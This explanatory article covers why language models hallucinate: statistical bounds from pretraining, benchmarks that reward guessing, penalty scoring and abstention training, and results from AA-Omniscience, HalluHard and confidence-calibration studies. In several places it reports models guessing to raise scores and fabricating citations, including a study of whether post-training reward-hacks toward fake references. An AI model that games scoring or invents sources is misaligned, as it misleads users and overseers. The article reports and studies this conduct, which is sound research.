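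Kalai and Vempala did not include questions or the option of abstaining. The 2025 paper adds both. For birthdays, its bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent and reads

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20 percent, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 19 percent. With a million examples it is only about 8 percent, so the round figure of 20 percent holds only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, which means that no proof could raise the minimum much further.

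In line with the theorem, models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times in any large body of text, but have much more difficulty with a date of death that appears in one obituary. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to make mistakes about facts that follow from a rule. *Innovation* (2026) extends the earlier theorem by showing that if any facts are missing from the training text, a calibrated model must sometimes produce statements that are not in that text, and that with high probability a fixed fraction of these statements are false.

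Scholarly references fit this explanation less well. Authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should be singletons, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. They give a similar explanation for errors in letter counting. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text as tokens rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Neither case contradicts the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. But the singleton rate leaves out errors caused by limited storage and failed recall, which may be most of the errors for prominent subjects.

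### How a model can escape the bound

The theorem applies in practice to base models, which have only been pretrained. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The bound permits this because the model's δ is close to 1, since all of its output is one response that is rare in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which abstains whenever neither applies. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can move a model away from the statistics of its training text. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

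A model that escapes the bound can give only a narrower range of answers. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. These show that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The program with a database fails in the second way, because it can't answer anything outside its fixed list. A general assistant that abstained whenever it had any doubt would also withhold many correct answers.

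### Why guessing raises test scores

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model therefore gets a higher average score by answering whenever it has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations.

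The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. The average score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence threshold t, set

L = t/(1 − t)

The average score is then p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

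At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it loses 3 (the 2025 preprint gives 2, a misprint). The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Error costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Error costs 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A model that is 60 percent confident should therefore answer when an error costs 1 point and abstain when it costs 3.

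Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher can depend on how wrong answers are scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

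When the question stated that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its rate of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had been right to abstain in most of those cases.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to use "open rubrics", in which the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and a model can't adjust to the penalty if it isn't stated. They tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

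The safeguard lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy, with Grok 4 falling from 0.49 to 0.36, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every score, and Grok 4 went from 0.22 to 0.26. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, because it made models more cautious. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it did not. But the models were not nearly cautious enough when the penalty was larger. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

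Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so these tests are less realistic than ordinary questions. Their three categories also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### Training models with penalties for errors

A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the paper, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers use scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods. Developers can also use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The effect of the scoring rule is easier to test in that case.

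In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with two rewards. Both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. The binary reward also gave −1 for an abstention, such as "I don't know". The ternary reward, which corresponds to t = 0.5, gave 0 for an abstention.

The training method has the model write a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose one response is wrong and another is "I don't know". The binary reward gives both −1, so training favors neither over the other. The ternary reward gives "I don't know" a higher score than the wrong answer, so training makes it more likely. If the group also contains a correct answer, "I don't know" can score below average, and training then makes it less likely.

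The results below are averages over four sets of questions that the models answered from memory, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (prompt only) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None (prompt only) | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
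| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ternary reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

This is the best direct evidence for the incentive argument. With the same starting models and method, the binary reward eliminated abstention and increased errors, while the ternary reward cut errors by more than half. The models also abstained selectively. After ternary training, both were right on about 60 percent of the questions they attempted, up from 38 percent for Llama and 27 percent for Qwen. The share of all questions answered correctly fell by only about 1 percentage point for Llama, but by 4 for Qwen, nearly a fifth of its correct answers.

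Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training reward that is higher for expressing uncertainty than for giving a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in one test and 27.5 percent in another. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms, and most of the abstentions were on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

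This kind of training can also fail. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model trained with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 increasingly abstains and can't recover. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always score above average in these groups, so the model abstains more and more before it has found the correct answers it could give. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same reward and training stalls.

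*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The arithmetic of the penalty is still correct, but training may never lead a model to the behaviour that would earn the highest score.

A fixed penalty also builds one threshold into the model, although a doctor and a quiz player would want different ones. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states. This applies the idea of an open rubric to training. The method largely preserved the models' general abilities. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments above were fairly small, and most of the questions were short with checkable answers, so it is unclear how well the approach works for long answers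 from the largest commercial models.

### Whether grading is the whole explanation

Developers also train models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance and don't check the facts, the model will learn to sound confident regardless of what the benchmarks reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes this argument but offers no new data for it.

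The evidence on RLHF is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, RLHF did not reduce wrong answers on average. The rate was 57.8 percent for Llama and 62.5 percent for Qwen, slightly higher than with prompting alone. The difference could arise because raters may recognise a common misconception, but few would notice a wrong date in an obscure biography.

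Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that training rewards models for appearing to support their claims. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. He put 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points.

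Naboulsi then built an automatic judge that scored only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed. It chose the post-trained models' output 86 percent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. This shows how a careless rater could reward fabrication, but no human raters took part. The models may also have produced citations simply because the prompt asked for them. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the pressure to fabricate was greatest, but this did not happen. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

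Customers may add to the pressure to guess. Xing, an academic who criticised the OpenAI paper in The Conversation, argues that users want a confident answer to every question and that working out whether a model is certain enough to answer takes extra computation. In his view, business incentives will therefore keep hallucinations in consumer products. Companies do sometimes release commercial models that often abstain, though. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt contained nothing about scoring.

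In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive theory. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, has to continue the text and cannot detect that it lacks a fact, because a low probability for a word shows only that the word is unusual in that context. In their view, a model that says "I don't know" is reproducing a pattern from its training, and only an outside check can prevent false answers. As evidence, they report tests in which a program called a "Licensing Oracle" stopped every false answer by comparing each claim with a structured database and forcing the model to abstain when the claim failed.

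That result shows that a reliable reference source works for the facts it contains. It doesn't rule out changing the reward, and the training experiments are evidence that this can work. "I don't know" is a continuation that a model can learn to produce, and Wei and colleagues' models produced it mostly where they would have been wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov also describe the OpenAI theory as only about incentives, although its first half is a proof that pretraining produces errors even from perfect data. Their objection does fit the errors that remained after ternary training, when Llama still answered a fifth of all questions wrongly.

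Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain those remaining errors more persuasively in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A penalty for wrong answers sets how confident a model must be before it answers, but if the model is similarly confident in its right and wrong answers, any threshold that blocks the errors also blocks correct answers. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. They argue that developers are often unwilling to give up that many, and so release models that tend to answer rather than abstain.

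This trade-off was milder for GPT-5-mini. By default, it made about 73 percent fewer errors than when it was instructed to guess, but it also gave about 27 percent fewer correct answers.

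## How often answers from memory are wrong

No single percentage describes how reliable a model is, as GPT-5-mini's trade-off between errors and correct answers shows. One user may care what share of questions a model gets right, and another what share of its answers are wrong. A developer deciding when to run a search may care most about how the model responds to questions it can't answer correctly. A model can do very well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

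The choice of questions and the definition of an error affect the measured error rate even more. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of around 1 percent for its GPT-5 models in one test of long answers from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reported rates of 65 to 85 percent for models of the same family in another test.

### Scoring short answers

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark with the coal coke question, had 6,000 questions when Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025. The questions covered 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded unclear ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case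 decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on leading models to make sure the set was hard enough.

The models answer from memory, and another model grades each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from the number of answers in each group:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

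hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The paper calls the net score the "Omniscience Index". A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, so the score is above zero only if a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer.

The table below gives these measures for six models. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, and all except the net scores are percentages. "Neither" covers partly correct answers and abstentions. The last column shows wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answered a newer set of questions than the other models.

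| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate | Errors among right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 49 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | about 0 | 64 | 50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81 | 56 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 56 | 38 | 6 | 18 | 86 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57 | 13 |

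GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models at launch, but GPT-5 attempted nearly every question and got more wrong than right. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model, gave fewer than half as many correct answers but had a higher net score because it usually abstained. Its hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, although its definite answers were wrong slightly more often. A low hallucination rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. A low rate is more useful in a product with a search tool, where an abstention can trigger a search, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit such products.

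GPT-5.5 shows the same split. It ranked first for accuracy in an Artificial Analysis table from earlier in 2026, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* puts its hallucination rate at 85.53 percent at the high reasoning setting, compared with 36.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. About three in five of GPT-5.5's definite answers were right, so the hallucination rate is not the share of its answers that were false.

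The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20 percent. A new version correctly answers 30 of the questions on which the old one abstained, and nothing else changes. It still gets 10 wrong but now abstains on only 10, so its hallucination rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50 percent.

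Among open models in the launch results, accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. General ability was a weak predictor of the net score. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scores below newer ones on most tests, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking or Grok 4 Fast.

Whether an answer counts as an error sometimes depends on the grading rules. The launch instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of the software library NumPy, although they describe the answer as correct but incomplete. They also accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73 metres, despite a general rule that a number must be right to its last significant figure. Such cases probably affect exact scores more than comparisons between models, because the same grader is used for every model.

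### What changed between November 2025 and December 2026

At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the measure and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, with accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

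In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. This revised version of the test, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or had errors. It also uses a different grading model, and warns that scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

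Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the progress. Changing graders also adds a smaller uncertainty. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its wider set of tests in August, scores on the affected tests rose slightly.

Fable's accuracy score counts correct answers, and its net score subtracts the wrong ones. The gap of 12 points between them means that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. That is only about an eighth of the 91 percent that it answered either rightly or wrongly, and Fable is much more likely to be right than any model was at launch. But it failed to give a correct answer to 21 percent of the questions, and in over half of those cases it still gave a wrong one.

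Extra thinking makes little difference at this level. Fable's accuracy is 77 percent at the high setting, 78 percent at the next setting up and 79 percent at the maximum. All three entries are labelled "default fallback", which presumably means a less capable model answered any questions Anthropic's safeguards flagged. If so, the scores measure the product as customers use it, rather than what Fable's own weights contain.

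Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, are at the other extreme, with hallucination rates of about 4 percent. Whatever their accuracy, they can't have given wrong answers to more than about 4 percent of all the questions, against Fable's 12. Their accuracy must be a good deal lower than Fable's, however. The three highest net scores belong to Fable at different settings, and the lowest of these is 64. If a Gemini 4 model has accuracy A, its wrong answers come to 0.04 × (1 − A), so its net score is

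100 × (A − 0.04 × (1 − A))

For this to be no higher than 64, A can be at most about 66 percent, allowing for rounding. A Gemini 4 model with 65 percent accuracy would have answered 1.4 percent of the questions wrongly, or about 2 percent of its right and wrong answers combined. With 40 percent accuracy, the figures would be 2.4 percent and about 6 percent.

The better choice of model depends on how much harm an error does. Under the scoring rule with an adjustable penalty, a Gemini 4 model with 65 percent accuracy would score higher than Fable once the penalty for an error exceeded about 1.3 correct answers. If its accuracy were 40 percent, the penalty would have to be about four. The more cautious model could easily be worth the lost answers to someone checking drug doses, while Fable is probably better for someone collecting leads that they will verify anyway.

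LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8 percent. Its name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters, far too few to hold much of the specialised knowledge that the questions require. It presumably abstains on nearly everything. If it got 5 percent of the questions right, for example, a hallucination rate of 8 percent would mean that it got 7.6 percent wrong, so most of its definite answers would be false.

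Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models uses an index that gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. If a model with Fable's results correctly answered one more question on which it had abstained, its index score would fall slightly, because the higher hallucination rate would lower the score more than the added accuracy would raise it. The effect is tiny for one question, but a formula meant to discourage guessing should not lower a model's score for a correct answer.

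None of these figures estimates how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. The questions are designed so that only an expert would know the answers, and the latest version leaves out those that had become easy. Everyday questions should therefore produce fewer errors. But the test's system prompt lowers the measured error rate by inviting models to admit ignorance, and most users never include such an instruction. All the questions in the launch version are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to questions about other places.

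### Tests that became too easy

AA-Omniscience's penalty for wrong answers is based on an idea from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. SimpleQA's short questions each have one answer, and its designers avoided facts that change over time. The test is still hard for some models working from memory, such as o4-mini, but models with search nearly solve it. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90 percent for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1 percent for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. SimpleQA's designers estimate that about 3 percent of its questions contain errors, which leaves little room for higher scores.

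The low rate for GPT-5 models mentioned above comes from LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. In a report published with the models, OpenAI put their hallucination rate at around 1 percent, even without browsing. LongFact's checking program, SAFE, splits each answer into individual claims and runs several Google searches for each claim. A language model then decides whether the results support it.

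Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE reads only the short extracts shown in search results. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. They also consider the topics too easy, since models make more errors about subjects that have no Wikipedia page. A rate of 1 percent is therefore good evidence that these models can write accurately about well-covered subjects, but weak evidence that they can do so about obscure ones.

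### Long answers with sources

HalluHard is meant to be harder on both counts. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come from bar exams and earlier tests of legal research tools. One is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an assault, the defendant said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions draw on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half on papers with more than 1,000. The team used only papers published up to 2023 and guidelines available before that year, so that the models would probably have seen them in training.

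After each answer, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge then works in several steps:

1. It picks out atomic claims that come with a reference.
2. It searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough.
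3. It opens the most relevant pages and PDFs and selects the passages that bear on the claim.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists as described, and whether that work supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as one. For example, a model might correctly state that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy but cite a guideline that doesn't mention this. The rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number of claims the judge could check. It is an upper estimate of the share of these claims that are false, assuming the judge is right.

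Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks for invented software. A whole answer fails if it tells the user to install a nonexistent package, or if it imports something or calls a function that doesn't exist. One example is `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible name for a function that the data library pandas doesn't have.

These are the results for some of the models, in percent. The average combines the share of failed claims in three subjects with the share of failed answers in programming.

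| Model | Average | Medicine | Research | Law | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
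| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 38.2 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 |

All of these models date from 2025, and the best current ones may well do better, because scores on short questions have risen so much since then. Within each family, the more capable models already had lower rates.

To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours examining more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0 percent of the verdicts about references and 87.9 percent of those about content. On content, SAFE agreed with the consensus 81.8 percent of the time, and the two students agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time. The judge's disagreement with the students on roughly one content verdict in eight is too small to explain a failure rate of 84 percent, but it makes a gap of two or three points between models unreliable. The check also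 covered only one subject.

#### Invented references and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist, the model described it wrongly, or the work doesn't support the claim. The last problem is harder to notice than the others because a reader who looks up the title will find a real paper, often on the right subject, and has to read it to discover that it doesn't contain the claim.

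Fan and colleagues give separate rates for reference failures and content failures on the research questions. A claim with an invented reference counts as both, since a paper that doesn't exist can't support it. Subtracting the reference failures from the content failures therefore leaves the claims whose reference was real but didn't support them. The table divides each model's claims this way, in percent.

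| Model | Invented or wrong reference | Real reference, claim unsupported | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

Search removed most of the invented references for both models. It also halved the share of Opus 4.5's claims whose reference was real but didn't support them, but it hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Opus 4.5 made more use of encyclopedic sources. If so, some of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from choosing sources that it could read, and a user who needs citations to original research would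 benefit less.

The results from memory fit what is known about how models store facts. A paper's title is repeated in other papers, web pages and reference lists, but its detailed findings may appear only in the paper itself. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be why models get a paper's content wrong more often than its reference. They see a similar pattern in programming, where models invent function calls more often than packages, perhaps because package names appear on the web far more often than descriptions of what each function does.

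#### Longer conversations and more thinking

When models had to cite sources, they failed more often in later answers. A model sees the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own mistakes, and between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later. A user who spots an invented source may therefore do better to start a new conversation. In programming, the failure rate fell as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues found that requests tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, which gave models fewer chances to invent things.

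Thinking helped only some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4 percent without thinking to 28.8 percent with a little, rose to 33.5 percent at medium effort, and fell to 25.7 percent at high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every setting. It cited 734 works at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, and each additional citation is another chance to be wrong.

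### Law, medicine, research and code

In HalluHard, models working from memory failed about twice as often on medical and research questions as on legal ones. The questions differ too much for this to show that chatbots know law better than medicine. Many of the legal questions concern settled rules that textbooks and court decisions repeat, while the medical questions require a model to recall what particular guidelines say. Half of the research questions involve little-cited papers. Programming is even harder to compare with the other subjects, because one invented function fails an entire programming answer, while answers in the other subjects are scored claim by claim.

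The results with search suggest that much of the gap between subjects comes from having to remember sources. Without search, Opus 4.5's error rates ranged from 25.7 percent in programming to 85.6 percent in medicine. With search, its rates in all four subjects were between 29 and 33 percent, but GPT-5.2's stayed far apart, at 15.8 percent in programming and 52.6 percent in research. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

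The best model also varies by subject. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but because rankings can vary this much by subject, a hospital or law firm has reason to test models on the kinds of questions it asks instead of relying on an overall ranking.

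Users also discover errors more easily in some subjects than in others. If a model writes a call to a function that doesn't exist, the program usually stops with an error message the first time that line runs. If it attributes a recommendation to a medical guideline that doesn't contain it, the user gets no such warning. Medicine was also among the subjects in HalluHard where models working from memory failed most.

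## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

A developer could set a rule such as "state it only if you are sure" to prevent errors that users are unlikely to notice. The rule requires a signal that is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. Researchers have tried the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and activity inside the network. All four provide some information but fail in different ways.

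### Measuring confidence

Suppose three models each answer ten questions, get six right and attach a confidence to every answer.

- Model A gives 90 percent for five answers, four of them right, and 50 percent for the other five, two of them right.
- Model B gives 60 percent for all ten.
- Model C gives 60 percent for its six right answers and 50 percent for its four wrong ones.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. Model A is 10 points too confident in both groups, so its error is 0.10. Model B's error is 0. Model C's answers were all right in the first group and all wrong in the second, so its error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44.

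The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For model A it is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.21

A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average.

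| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to show, because any threshold keeps all ten or none. Model C has by far the worst calibration, yet a threshold of 55 percent would remove every error and keep every right answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about models like B, because constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always gives a calibration error of zero. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, but it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Judging whether confidence can support a rule therefore requires AUROC, or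 a comparison of the model's Brier score with the score that constant confidence would get.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

The probability that a model assigns to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Calculating this takes almost no computing power, but many commercial providers don't reveal the token probabilities.

The result measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model that is certain of a date may still give "12 May 1931" a modest probability, because it could equally have written "May 12, 1931" or started with "It was". When a model thinks before answering, the probabilities can instead be too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a model usually settles on an answer while it thinks. The final answer then largely repeats what the model has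 already written, so its probability is high whether it is right or wrong.

In the main test, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.36. Somewhat like model C, it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but greatly overstated the chance that an answer was right. The questions came with paragraphs to read, however, so this was not a test of memory alone.

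### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for it, which can be done with any commercial model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them give a probability with every answer. One of the four question categories tests exact recall, such as the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The others cover spatial puzzles, arithmetic, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

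Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Its stated confidence was less accurate than saying "50 percent" every time, which always scores 0.25. Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test, but it scored worse than models from the previous generation.

One human volunteer scored 0.105, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the best models can match a person. On this evidence, though, the volunteer was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at separating answers from guesses. Gemini answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 percent confidence every time. Its actual confidence ratings lowered that score by a little over a quarter. The volunteer answered only 70.5 percent correctly, which would have given a score of 0.208 with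 constant confidence, but the volunteer's actual ratings cut that in half. The volunteer had internet access and so could often tell whether a search had found the answer.

Stated confidence is less reliable in long answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested five models on biographies. Their calibration error ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when they rated individual claims, and from 0.28 to 0.48 when they rated whole sentences. A sentence often combines several claims, and one error, such as a wrong date, makes the whole sentence false.

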